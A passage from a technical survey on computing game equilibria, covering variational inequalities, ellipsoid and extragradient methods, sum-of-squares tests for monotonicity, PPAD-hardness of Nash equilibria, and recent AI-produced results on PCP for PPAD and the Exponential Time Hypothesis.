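G(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for all x in X.

In a concave game with separate choice sets, the solutions of the variational inequality are exactly the equilibria. Sakos (2025) credits this theorem to Alain Bensoussan in *Lecture 16—Foundations of Variational Inequalities*. If x* is an equilibrium, no player's payoff rises in any permitted direction, and adding up these conditions gives the inequality. Conversely, suppose x* solves the inequality, and let x differ from x* only in player i's choice. Then ∇ᵢuᵢ(x*)·(xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ≤ 0. A concave function lies below its tangent, so player i's payoff at x is at most uᵢ(x*) + ∇ᵢuᵢ(x*)·(xᵢ − x*ᵢ), and hence at most uᵢ(x*).

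The same argument works for approximate solutions. Define the gap at x as the largest value of G(x)·(x − y) over all y in X. If the gap is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Computing the gap only requires maximising a linear function over X, so an algorithm can easily check whether to stop. The gap can be much larger than the possible gains. When both firms produce 3 units, G = (−3, −3) and the gap is 18, reached at y = (6, 6), although each firm could gain only 2.25.

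Rewriting the problem as a variational inequality does not make it easy. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues note that variational inequalities are PPAD-hard even when G is linear and ε is a constant (*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, 2025). Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that finding equilibria is PPAD-hard even if all payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree and the choice sets are boxes.

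### Cutting planes and the ellipsoid method

In a monotone game, evaluating G at a single point x gives information about every equilibrium. If x* is an equilibrium, monotonicity gives

G(x)·(x − x*) ≥ G(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0.

Every equilibrium therefore lies in the half-space of points z with G(x)·(z − x) ≤ 0, and a search can discard all other points. For the two firms, evaluating G at (3, 3) shows that their total output in equilibrium is at least 6.

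In the game with three equilibria, two such cuts can remove all three. At (0.5, 0.5), G is (−0.5, −0.5), and the cut keeps only points with z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. At (−0.5, −0.5), the cut keeps only points with z₁ + z₂ ≤ −1, so no point remains after both cuts.

The ellipsoid method makes repeated cuts of this kind. It starts with a ball that contains X. If the centre lies outside X, the method cuts along a hyperplane between the centre and X, which a procedure called a separation oracle returns. If the centre lies in X and its gap is at most ε, the method stops. Otherwise, it cuts through the centre using G and encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid. In the version that Anagnostides and colleagues use, each step multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(5d)), where d is the total number of coordinates.

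The usual proof that the method succeeds assumes that the target set has positive volume, below which the ellipsoid's volume cannot shrink. But the set of equilibria may be a single point, and a cut may even pass through it, as *Resolvent Ellipsoid for Minty Set Inclusions* (Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet, 2026) illustrates. In matching pennies every cut does so, because the vector G at (a, b) is (−4b, 4a), and the line through (a, b) perpendicular to G contains the equilibrium (0, 0). Anagnostides and colleagues give a numerical example of a variational inequality for which the plain ellipsoid method fails.

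They repair it by adding one step. From the centre x, the algorithm moves to x̃, the point of X nearest to x − ηG(x), where η = 1/(2L) and L is a Lipschitz constant of G, meaning that G changes by at most L times the distance moved. The algorithm then cuts through x as before, but in the direction G(x̃) instead of G(x). In matching pennies L = 4, so η = 1/8. If the matcher plays heads with probability 0.7 and the mismatcher with probability 0.5, the plain cut is the horizontal line through that point and the equilibrium. The extra step moves to (0.7, 0.4), where G is (0.4, 0.8). The resulting tilted cut leaves the equilibrium about 0.09 inside the half-space that the algorithm keeps.

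In general, we get the margin by splitting G(x̃)·(x − x*) into G(x̃)·(x̃ − x*) and G(x̃)·(x − x̃). The first part is at least zero by monotonicity. The second is at least L‖x − x̃‖², because G cannot change much over such a short step. If the gap at x exceeds ε, then x and x̃ are at least ε/(B + 4RL) apart, where B bounds the length of G and R is the radius of the starting ball. Each cut through a point of X therefore leaves a margin of order ε² around every equilibrium. If the ellipsoid became too thin, some point of X within that margin would lie outside it, so one of the cuts would have removed a point it could not remove. The method must therefore find an approximate solution before then. Its running time is polynomial in d, log(B/ε) and log L.

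Polynomial-time algorithms for monotone games existed before this one. Hans-Jakob Lüthi applied the ellipsoid method to variational inequalities in 1985, but his analysis required strong monotonicity, meaning that (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) is at least a positive constant times ‖x − y‖². Later methods evaluate G at several points xₜ and take a weighted average x̄ of them, with weights wₜ chosen so that Σₜ wₜG(xₜ)·(xₜ − y) ≤ ε for every y in X. By monotonicity, x̄ then satisfies G(y)·(x̄ − y) ≤ ε for every y, which, with a Lipschitz bound, implies that the gap at x̄ is small.

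The extra-step method requires only the Minty condition, which is weaker than full monotonicity. This condition holds if there is a point x* with G(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for all x in X. Anagnostides and colleagues give a counterexample showing that averaging can fail under this condition.

Soleymani and colleagues replace the extra step with a point x⁺ that satisfies x⁺ = x − ηG(x⁺), adjusted at the boundary of X. This method does not need a Lipschitz constant and also handles set-valued maps, which arise when payoffs have kinks. For small ε, it needs on the order of d² log(R²/(ηε)) such points. The bound counts finding each point as a single call, although it requires solving a separate problem.

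### The extragradient method and its last iterate

The ellipsoid method is slow for games with many variables, because halving ε takes on the order of d² more cuts. In 1976 G. M. Korpelevich proposed a simpler method, the extragradient method. It computes x̃ as above but then moves from x to the point of X nearest to x − ηG(x̃), so the players look ahead one step and use the slopes there.

Matching pennies shows why the look-ahead matters. An ordinary gradient step with η = 1/8 multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.12, so the players spiral outwards. An extragradient step with the same η multiplies it by about 0.90.

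In any monotone game, one extragradient step with η = 1/(2L) reduces the squared distance to every equilibrium by at least (3/4)‖x − x̃‖². The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance D², so at least one of the first T points has ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ D/√(0.75T). The gap at that point is at most (B + 4RL)‖x − x̃‖, so the method reaches a gap of ε in O(1/ε²) steps.

This bound applies to the best point so far, which an algorithm can recognise by computing each point's gap. The last point matters more when the method describes how people learn by playing, because it represents the strategies they are currently playing. The whole sequence converges to an equilibrium, because some subsequence approaches one and the distance to that equilibrium never increases. But this argument gives no convergence rate for the last point.

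Related methods have explicit rates for the residual of the point they return, which measures how far that point is from satisfying the equilibrium conditions. Soleymani and colleagues report that Halpern-type methods, which pull each new point slightly back towards the starting point, need about 1/ε evaluations of G, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the residual below ε. The proximal point method, which repeatedly moves to the point x⁺ described above, has a squared residual of order 1/k after k steps, and accelerated versions reach order 1/k².

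None of these rates is polynomial in log(1/ε). For ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, a method that takes 1/ε evaluations needs about 10¹⁵ of them, whereas the number of ellipsoid cuts grows in proportion to the 50 bits. For ε = 0.01 and a million variables, the simpler methods are more practical, because some of their bounds do not depend explicitly on the dimension. Under strong monotonicity, even an ordinary gradient step of suitable size shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor, as it does for the two firms.

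### Zero-sum games

Suppose one player chooses x and receives f(x, y), and the other chooses y and receives −f(x, y). The game is concave if f is concave in x and convex in y. It is then also monotone. To see this, take two joint choices (x, y) and (x′, y′). Concavity in x and convexity in y give four tangent inequalities:

- ∇ₓf(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≥ f(x′, y) − f(x, y)
- ∇ₓf(x′, y′)·(x − x′) ≥ f(x, y′) − f(x′, y′)
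- ∇ᵧf(x, y)·(y − y′) ≥ f(x, y) − f(x, y′)
- ∇ᵧf(x′, y′)·(y′ − y) ≥ f(x′, y′) − f(x′, y)

The left-hand sides add up to the expression that must be non-negative in a monotone game, and the right-hand sides cancel to zero.

With equal weights, Rosen's test does not limit how strongly the players influence each other. The mixed second derivatives of the payoffs enter the Jacobian J with opposite signs and cancel in J + Jᵀ, so the game passes the test if f has strictly negative curvature in x and strictly positive curvature in y. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) remarks that the test restricts these derivatives in two-player games equivalent to zero-sum games, but this is not true when the weights are equal.

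Differentiable zero-sum games with three or more players need not be monotone, although Sakos states that all differentiable zero-sum games are. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has only one available choice and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs, but finding an equilibrium remains exactly as hard as before.

Zero-sum polymatrix games are an exception with many players. Each player is a node in a network and plays a bimatrix game with every neighbour, using the same mixed strategy in each game. A player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games, and all players' payoffs always add up to zero. For instance, three players might each play matching pennies with the other two.

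In a zero-sum polymatrix game, G is linear, so G(x) = Mx for some matrix M, and x·Mx is minus the sum of all payoffs, which is zero for every joint strategy x. For any two joint strategies x and y, the midpoint is also a joint strategy, so (x + y)·M(x + y) = 0. Since x·Mx and y·My are zero, x·My + y·Mx is also zero. Therefore (x − y)·M(x − y) = 0, and the game is monotone. Without the zero-sum restriction, finding a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard.

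Matrix games, which are two-player zero-sum games with a finite payoff table A, can be solved by linear programming, without the ellipsoid method for variational inequalities. The row player chooses a mixed strategy x and a number v to maximise v, subject to Σₐ xₐAₐᵦ ≥ v for every column b. The columns are the opponent's pure actions, and it suffices to check these. In matching pennies the constraints are 2x − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2x ≥ v, with solution x = 1/2 and v = 0. The dual program gives the column player's strategy. Linear programs with rational data have rational solutions of polynomial length, so algorithms can compute an exact equilibrium of a matrix game in polynomial time.

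### When the weights are known

Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number does not change which choices that player prefers. If a game satisfies Rosen's condition with weights rᵢ given in the input, an algorithm can replace each payoff uᵢ with rᵢuᵢ. The rescaled game is monotone and has the same equilibria, so the methods above apply.

A player who can gain at most δ in the rescaled game can gain at most δ/rᵢ in the original one, so the algorithm sets δ to ε times the smallest weight. Its running time depends on the logarithms of δ, B and L, so a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ adds only about a hundred bits of precision. Rosen's class is therefore solvable in polynomial time when the weights are given.

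Anagnostides and colleagues do not need to know the weights in harmonic games. These are finite games with positive weights wᵢ and a fully mixed strategy for each player, such that the players' weighted gains from switching to these strategies sum to zero at every combination of actions. The algorithm treats the weights as additional unknowns and searches over the pairs (wᵢ, wᵢxᵢ), in which the Minty condition becomes linear. This works because suitable weights are never smaller than 2^(−p), where p is a polynomial in the size of the game. It is not known whether all games in Rosen's class can be solved in polynomial time when the weights are unknown.

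### Checking the condition with sums of squares

If all payoffs are quadratic, the Jacobian is constant and its eigenvalues determine whether Rosen's condition holds. Otherwise the condition must be checked at infinitely many points, which can be difficult. For example, *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) reports that a class of network games always satisfied Rosen's Jacobian test in extensive numerical tests, but it proves uniqueness only for two players and leaves the general case as a conjecture.

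*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for games with polynomial payoffs of degree 3 or more, deciding whether a game is concave and deciding whether it is monotone are both strongly NP-hard. This means that both problems stay hard even if all the numbers in the input are small.

The proof starts from a result of Amir Ali Ahmadi and Georgina Hall that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a cubic polynomial is convex on a box. Changing the sign makes this a question of whether a cubic polynomial p is concave. To reduce this to testing whether a game is concave, the proof uses a game in which player 1 chooses all the variables and receives p, while player 2 always receives zero. For monotonicity, the two players split the variables and both receive p. The negated pseudo-gradient is then −∇p, which is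 monotone exactly when p is concave.

Anagnostides and colleagues found that checking the weaker Minty condition is also hard. It is coNP-complete even for two-player games with bilinear payoffs on polytopes, so short proofs exist when the condition fails but probably not always when it holds. Their algorithm can be run without checking the condition first, and an extended version returns either an approximate solution or a proof that the condition fails. A check is still needed to know that an equilibrium is unique.

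Leon and colleagues developed a sequence of sufficient tests for monotonicity. With equal weights, let S(x) = ½(J(x) + J(x)ᵀ). The game is monotone if and only if yᵀS(x)y ≤ 0 for every x in X and every vector y of length 1. With polynomial payoffs, this expression is a polynomial in x and y. Each test computes the smallest number λ for which an algebraic identity proves that λ − yᵀS(x)y is never negative.

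The simplest such identity writes the polynomial as a sum of squares. In the two-firm game, λ = −1 works, because for every y of length 1

−1 − yᵀS(x)y = (y₁ + y₂)².

The largest eigenvalue is therefore at most −1, so the game is strictly monotone. In general, the identity may also contain sums of squares multiplied by the polynomials whose non-negativity defines X, and terms that vanish on the set in question, such as multiples of 1 − y·y.

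Level ℓ of the hierarchy limits the degree of the terms. At a fixed level, finding the best λ is a semidefinite program, meaning that it optimises a linear function over matrices without negative eigenvalues. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time. Each level gives an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of S(x) over all x in X. The bounds never get worse as ℓ grows, and they converge to the true maximum under a mild algebraic condition on X. A bound of zero or less proves that the game is monotone.

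If S(x) is negative definite everywhere, some finite level of the hierarchy is enough to prove it. Leon and colleagues also show that monotone games where S(x) is not negative definite everywhere have measure zero among monotone games of a given degree. Matrix games are among these exceptions, but their S(x) is zero, so λ = 0 works immediately. The hierarchy does not contradict the hardness result, because the level required may be very large.

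A game that fails the test may still satisfy Rosen's condition with unequal weights. For the game with payoffs −x₁²/2 + 4x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2, the largest eigenvalue of S is 1, so no level can certify monotonicity, although the weights 1 and 5 satisfy Rosen's condition. If the weights are known, multiplying each player's payoff by its weight before the test avoids this problem.

In practice, problem size is the main limit. On a laptop, Leon and colleagues certified a two-player game with payoffs of degree 4 in about 0.05 seconds. A related program for a game of degree 8 took about 38 seconds. They quote an estimate that sum-of-squares problems of degree 4 or 6 are currently feasible for at most about a dozen variables.

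The degree-8 program searched for the closest game that the method can certify as monotone, measuring distance by the largest change in any payoff coefficient. Leon and colleagues also applied this search to a zero-sum game without an equilibrium, in which one player forgets an earlier move. Player 1's payoff contains the term 10x₁x₂, which makes the game non-concave because player 1 controls both variables. The program removed this term, a change of 10, but also changed every other coefficient by 10. Deleting only that term gives a monotone game at the same distance that is much more like the original.

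## Finite games and the two-player case, 1994-2026

Linear programming quickly solves a bimatrix game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. When the two payoff tables are unrelated, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium. In 2005 and 2006, theorists proved that this problem is PPAD-complete by building games whose equilibria encode arithmetic.

### Nash's theorem in Papadimitriou's classification

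Papadimitriou proposed several complexity classes in 1994, including PPAD, PPA and PPP. PPAD rests on the fact that a line with one end must have another, applied to directed graphs. PPA applies the same fact to undirected graphs. PPP uses the pigeonhole principle, by which a function from a set into a smaller one must send two points to the same place. Papadimitriou also proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, even in three dimensions.

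Nash's map of 1951 turns every normal-form game into a Brouwer problem, so finding an equilibrium is, as Farina puts it, no harder than finding a Brouwer fixed point. The converse stayed open for more than a decade, because the maps that come from games might have been a special kind whose fixed points are easy to find. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that these fixed points are as hard to find as any others, by turning an arbitrary Brouwer problem into a game whose equilibria give its fixed points. The first version of their proof, from 2005, needed four players, but within months three were enough.

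### From a line to a map of the cube

The proof draws an End-of-a-Line graph on n-bit strings inside a cube. It divides the cube into cells, with the number of cells per side exponential in n. Each vertex becomes a short segment in its own part of the cube, and each arrow becomes a thin path of cells between two segments. In three dimensions the paths can pass each other without crossing. The circuits S and P compute the neighbours of any vertex, so a short program can determine whether a path runs through a given cell and in which direction.

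The program then assigns each cell one of four small movements: (α, 0, 0), (0, α, 0), (0, 0, α) or (−α, −α, −α). Cells away from the paths and the surface get the last of these, and every cell surrounding a path gets one of the other three. Averaging the movements of neighbouring cells gives a continuous map.

If the four movements have weights λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄, their average is α(λ₁ − λ₄, λ₂ − λ₄, λ₃ − λ₄). This is zero only when all four weights are equal, so a fixed point can occur only where all four kinds of cell meet. The wrapping makes them meet only at the ends of lines. They do not meet at the known end, because its path starts at the surface of the cube, where the movements match those of the surrounding cells, so any fixed point identifies a different end.

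### A circuit that feeds back into itself

The proof next writes this map as an arithmetic circuit, whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1. Its gates produce constants, copy, add, subtract, multiply by a constant, and compare two numbers. The circuit extracts the binary digits of the coordinates of a point x, runs the program on them, and adds the resulting movement to x. The proof then connects the output wires to the input wires. The gates now form a loop and can't be evaluated in order, so a solution is any assignment of numbers to the wires that satisfies all the gates at once. Because the output f(x) is fed back as the input x, every solution has x = f(x).

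MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) gives an example with three gates. The first sets a to 1/2, the second copies c into b, and the third sets c to 1 if a > b and to 0 if a < b, but allows c to be any number if a = b. If c were above 1/2, b would be greater than a, so c would have to be 0. If c were below 1/2, b would be less than a, so c would have to be 1. The only solution is therefore a = b = c = 1/2.

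This freedom is a problem when x lies very close to the border between two cells, because the gates that extract its digits may then return arbitrary numbers. The proof therefore averages the movement over many points around x. Only a small share of these points can lie near a border, so the errors there cannot cancel the movement at the other points and create a false fixed point.

### A game that adds two numbers

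The proof represents each number in the circuit by a player with two actions, 0 and 1, and the number is the probability that the player chooses 1. Each gate becomes a small game among a few players. Here is one that adds the numbers of players a and b and gives the sum to player c, with the help of a fourth player, w:

- If w chooses 0, w receives 1 for each of a and b that chooses 1.
- If w chooses 1, w receives 1 if c chooses 1.
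- Player c receives 1 for choosing a different action from w.

Suppose a chooses 1 with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.4. Action 0 then earns w an expected 0.7, and action 1 earns w the probability with which c chooses 1. If that probability were above 0.7, w would always choose 1, so c would always choose 0, a contradiction. If it were below 0.7, w would always choose 0, so c would always choose 1, again a contradiction. So c chooses 1 with probability exactly 0.7. For c to be willing to mix, w must choose each action half the time. When the probabilities for a and b add up to more than 1, c always chooses 1.

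The payoffs of a and b do not depend on w or c in this game, so the addition does not affect its inputs. The sum is also nearly correct when the equilibrium is only approximate. In a 0.01-approximate equilibrium with the same inputs, c's probability is within 0.021 of 0.7.

A comparison gate changes w's payoffs so that the first action's payoff depends only on a and the second action pays 1 if b chooses 1. Then c chooses 1 if a's number is larger and 0 if b's is larger. If the numbers are equal, w is indifferent and c's probability can be anything. No choice of payoffs could remove this ambiguity. The equilibrium correspondence has a closed graph, so if the output is 1 on one side of the tie and 0 on the other, both values must be possible at the tie.

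Combining the gate games gives a large game in which each player interacts with only a few others. Any equilibrium of this game determines the numbers on the wires, which give a fixed point, which in turn gives an end of a line.

### Two players act for everyone

A payoff table for m players with two actions each has 2^m entries per player, so the large game is still too big to write in normal form. The proof compresses it into a game between a few "lawyers" who act for all the small players. A lawyer's action is a choice of one client and an action for that client. The probabilities that a lawyer assigns to a client's two actions, rescaled to sum to 1, represent the client's mixed strategy.

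A lawyer might neglect clients whose games have low payoffs. To prevent this, the construction adds a high-stakes version of matching pennies, in which one lawyer tries to guess the number of the other's client. Each lawyer then chooses all clients about equally often. With 100 clients, a lawyer represents a client's value of 0.7 by playing that client's action 1 with probability about 0.007 and action 0 with probability about 0.003.

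Two small players who interact need different lawyers. Daskalakis and colleagues used three lawyers, and Chen and Deng reduced the number to two in 2006. In the addition game, w interacts with a, b and c, but these three do not interact with each other, so one lawyer can represent every player who carries a number and the other can represent every helper such as w. The payoffs must also be sums over pairs of players, because each lawyer picks only one client at a time. A gate that multiplies two variables would violate this condition, but the circuit does not need one.

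These proofs required an exponentially small ε because the cells were exponentially narrow. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng removed this requirement by folding the cube into many dimensions. A three-dimensional cube with 2³⁰ cells per side has 2⁹⁰ cells, each about a billionth as wide as the cube. A 30-dimensional cube with eight cells per side has the same number of cells, but each is an eighth as wide as the cube. The circuit can then tolerate much larger errors, so ε only has to be smaller than one over a certain polynomial. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) notes, this rules out an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, assuming that PPAD is hard.

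The result also covers games with slightly random payoffs. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time in the worst case, but it is fast on average after small random changes to the data. An equilibrium of a slightly altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so an algorithm that found equilibria quickly on average after such changes to the payoffs would give a fast randomised algorithm for all of PPAD.

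### Exact equilibria and Lemke-Howson paths

In a two-player game, once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, finding the probabilities is a linear problem. The column player's probabilities must make all the rows in use equally good and no other row better, which gives linear equations and inequalities, and the same holds for the row player's probabilities and the columns. A bimatrix game with rational payoffs therefore has an equilibrium with rational probabilities of polynomial length, which an algorithm can write out exactly. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) credits Chen, Deng and Teng with proving that computing an exact equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete too. With three players, the conditions contain products of two players' probabilities, and every equilibrium may be irrational.

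Trying every possible pair of action sets is impractical in large games, because 50 actions per player already give about 10³⁰ pairs. In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that moves from one candidate to the next along a path.

The algorithm gives a label to every action of either player. A mixed strategy carries the labels of the player's own unused actions and of the opponent's best responses to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when all labels appear, because then every action is either unused or a best response. In the stag hunt, the labels are S₁ and H₁ for the first hunter's stag and hare, and S₂ and H₂ for the second hunter's. Each hunter has three strategies with two labels, plus an artificial starting point at which both actions are unused:

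| Point | First hunter's labels | Second hunter's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S₁, H₁ | S₂, H₂ |
| Always stag | H₁, S₂ | H₂, S₁ |
| Stag with probability 1/8 | S₂, H₂ | S₁, H₁ |
| Always hare | S₁, H₂ | S₂, H₁ |

All four labels appear at the start. The algorithm drops one of them, say S₁, by moving the first hunter to the other point that has H₁, "always stag". This point also has S₂, which the second hunter already has. The second hunter therefore drops S₂ and keeps H₂ by moving to "always stag" as well. That point has S₁, so all four labels appear again, and the algorithm has found the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag. Dropping H₁ at the start leads instead to the equilibrium in which both hunt hares.

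The same rule also connects equilibria to each other. If the hunters begin at the mixed equilibrium and give up S₁, they end with both hunting hares. With S₁ given up, the moves thus form two lines, whose four ends are the artificial start and the three equilibria. Since each step and its direction are easy to compute, the Lemke-Howson algorithm shows, without Brouwer's theorem, that finding a bimatrix equilibrium is in PPAD. It also shows that a bimatrix game without ties of a certain kind has an odd number of equilibria.

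The directions of these lines give each equilibrium a sign, called its index. In the stag hunt, the two equilibria without randomisation have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. Lemke-Howson paths from the artificial start always lead to an equilibrium with index +1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) classifies the problem of finding such an equilibrium. PPADS is the variant of PPAD in which the known end is the start of a line and only the finish of a line counts as a solution. PPADS is at least as hard as PPAD, because any such finish also solves End-of-a-Line.

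In 2004, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which the Lemke-Howson algorithm takes a number of steps exponential in the number of actions, whichever label it drops first. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani later proved that finding the equilibrium at the end of a Lemke-Howson path is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. An algorithm that can return any equilibrium does not have to follow the path.

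### Why a third player spoils the zero-sum case

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is PPAD-hard, because adding a dummy player who has one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs turns any bimatrix game into a zero-sum game with the same exact and ε-approximate equilibria. In the stag hunt, for example, the dummy player receives −16 if both hunters choose the stag, −2 if both choose the hare, and −1 if they choose differently. The problem remains PPAD-hard if every player must have at least two actions, since the dummy player can have two identical ones.

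This does not contradict the fast algorithm for zero-sum polymatrix games, in which every payoff is a sum over pairs of players, because the dummy player's payoff in the stag hunt is not such a sum. If it were, the dummy's payoffs for the two combinations in which the hunters agree would have the same total as those for the two in which they differ, but the first total is −18 and the second is −2.

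The rank of A + B, where A and B are the payoff matrices of a bimatrix game, measures how far the game is from zero-sum, with rank 0 being zero-sum. Adsul, Garg, Mehta and Sohoni gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in rank-1 games in 2011, and Ruta Mehta proved in 2014 that the problem is already PPAD-hard at rank 3.

### Searching for a rough equilibrium

Finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game becomes easier when the required accuracy is constant, because some approximate equilibrium uses few actions. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved this in 2003 by random sampling. They started with an equilibrium (x, y) of a game with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. They then drew k actions at random from x and k from y, and had each player choose uniformly from their own list.

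The row player's payoff from a fixed action against the sampled column strategy is an average of k independent draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, it differs from the payoff against y by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same holds for the column player's actions. When k exceeds 2 ln(4n)/ε², the error probabilities for all 2n actions sum to less than 1, so some pair of lists has no such error. Every action in the row player's list is a best response to y, so it earns at least the equilibrium payoff minus ε/2 against the sampled column strategy. No other action earns more than the equilibrium payoff plus ε/2. Therefore the row player can gain at most ε by switching actions, and the same is true of the column player.

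An algorithm can check every pair of lists in n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, lists of 3,041 actions suffice, but there are about 10^36,000 pairs of them. The search is of theoretical interest because its running time is only quasi-polynomial when ε is constant. If the two-player problem at constant ε were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few theorists expect.

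With many players, sampling does not help in this way, because even a short list of candidate strategies for each player leaves exponentially many combinations. In 2015 Rubinstein proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete for some constant ε. His proof shows that the circuits remain hard when every gate may err by a fixed amount, but it does not give a usable value for that amount.

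*Pure-Circuit* supplied explicit constants by starting from a circuit problem without small numbers. Each wire carries 0, 1 or "neither", and logical gates behave as usual on 0 and 1. The PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it, and if the input is "neither", at least one output must be 0 or 1. PURIFY rules out the trivial assignment that labels every wire "neither" and makes finding a valid assignment PPAD-complete.

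*Pure-Circuit* uses this problem to prove hardness for arithmetic circuits in which every gate may err by any fixed amount below 0.1. It also studies polymatrix games with two actions per player, under the stricter requirement that every action a player uses has a payoff within ε of the best one. Finding such strategies is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/3, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds them for ε = 1/3.

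### A lower bound for two players

Proving that the search of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is nearly optimal again requires compressing a hard many-player game into a two-player game, but this time ε must stay constant. In the construction with lawyers, two randomly chosen clients out of m rarely interact, so the payoffs from the gate games shrink by a factor of about m and become smaller than any constant ε once m is large.

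Birthday repetition reduces the dilution by letting each lawyer act for a block of about √m clients at once. Suppose each side has m = 10,000 clients, each of whom interacts with three on the other side. Two random blocks of 100 clients form 10,000 pairs, and each pair interacts with probability 3/10,000, so on average three pairs interact. Mistakes are now detectable with a constant ε. However, each lawyer now has about N = 2^(√m) actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the original game takes about 2^m steps to solve, that is about N^(log N) steps, because m is about (log N)².

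This argument has a gap, because a lawyer who is within ε of the best payoff can still neglect a small fraction of clients completely. The original game must therefore be hard even when a small fraction of its players may do anything. For SAT, the PCP theorem provides this kind of robustness by making it hard to satisfy even most of a formula's conditions. Rubinstein's short account, *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017), explains that PPAD had no equivalent. Rubinstein built tools from PCP proofs into a reduction from End-of-a-Line. This gave a lower bound of n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) for some constant ε, assuming that End-of-a-Line takes nearly exponential time.

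*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, by Noah Golowich, extends the bound to an ε that shrinks as the game grows. Golowich generated its results with the model GPT-5.6-sol ultra. With blocks of k clients, ordinary birthday repetition dilutes the payoffs by a factor of m/k², so k²/m must be about ε. Since log N is roughly k, m is about (log N)²/ε and the lower bound is N^(log N/ε), weaker than the search's running time of N^(log N/ε²). Golowich instead gives one lawyer a few large blocks and the other many small blocks of size t. An economical code for the large blocks keeps log N close to t, while the dilution is only √m/t, so m can be about (log N)²/ε². The lower bound then matches the search's running time up to lower-order factors in the exponent, as long as ε stays well above 1/√N.

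### The PCP theorem for PPAD

Golowich's proof also assumes the missing PCP theorem, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein formulated as a conjecture in 2015. For games, it states that there are constants ε and δ for which the following problem is PPAD-complete: given a polymatrix game in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, find strategies such that all but a fraction δ of the players are within ε of their best payoff. The version used for lower bounds on running time also requires an efficient reduction that turns a circuit of size n into a game with n players, up to logarithmic factors.

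*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves two other formulations equivalent, one based on Pure-Circuit. It also relates the conjecture to a market problem in which buyers spend fixed budgets on goods and the task is to find prices at which supply roughly meets demand. The problem is PPAD-complete if every buyer must get a best affordable bundle. If buyers accept bundles that fall short of the best by a constant δ, no hardness proof existed for any δ.

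In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among them. "Quasilinear" describes the efficiency of the reduction. With such a theorem, Golowich's lower bound no longer needs two assumptions and rests only on the hardness of End-of-a-Line. The theorem also gives a simpler proof of Rubinstein's 2016 bound, by birthday repetition, but does not strengthen it.

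Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete certificates from the proof checker Lean for only 42% of the results in the release. They also report that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within days. Results with a Lean formalisation carry a badge in the collection, so anyone who wants to build on the PPAD theorem can check its entry for one. In a version of *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* dated November 17, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) still call the theorem a conjecture and assume it to prove one of their results.

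### After the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The remaining assumption, that End-of-a-Line takes nearly exponential time, took its name and much of its plausibility from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. (In a 3-SAT formula, each condition involves at most three variables.) OpenAI announced a disproof of the hypothesis on October 26, 2026, in a post titled *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. A Claude model had found the algorithm independently, and it also has a Lean formalisation.

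According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, Lean has checked that OpenAI's algorithm runs in

2^(O(n(log log n)²/√(log n)))

steps, times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The manuscript has a slightly better exponent, with log log n in place of its square. Either exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false.

The algorithm also solves End-of-a-Line, because the statement "v is an end other than the known one" can be written as a 3-SAT formula with a variable for each bit of v and for each gate in a few copies of S and P. If the circuits have total size n, the formula has O(n) variables, so the algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps. An assumption that End-of-a-Line requires 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0 would therefore be false.

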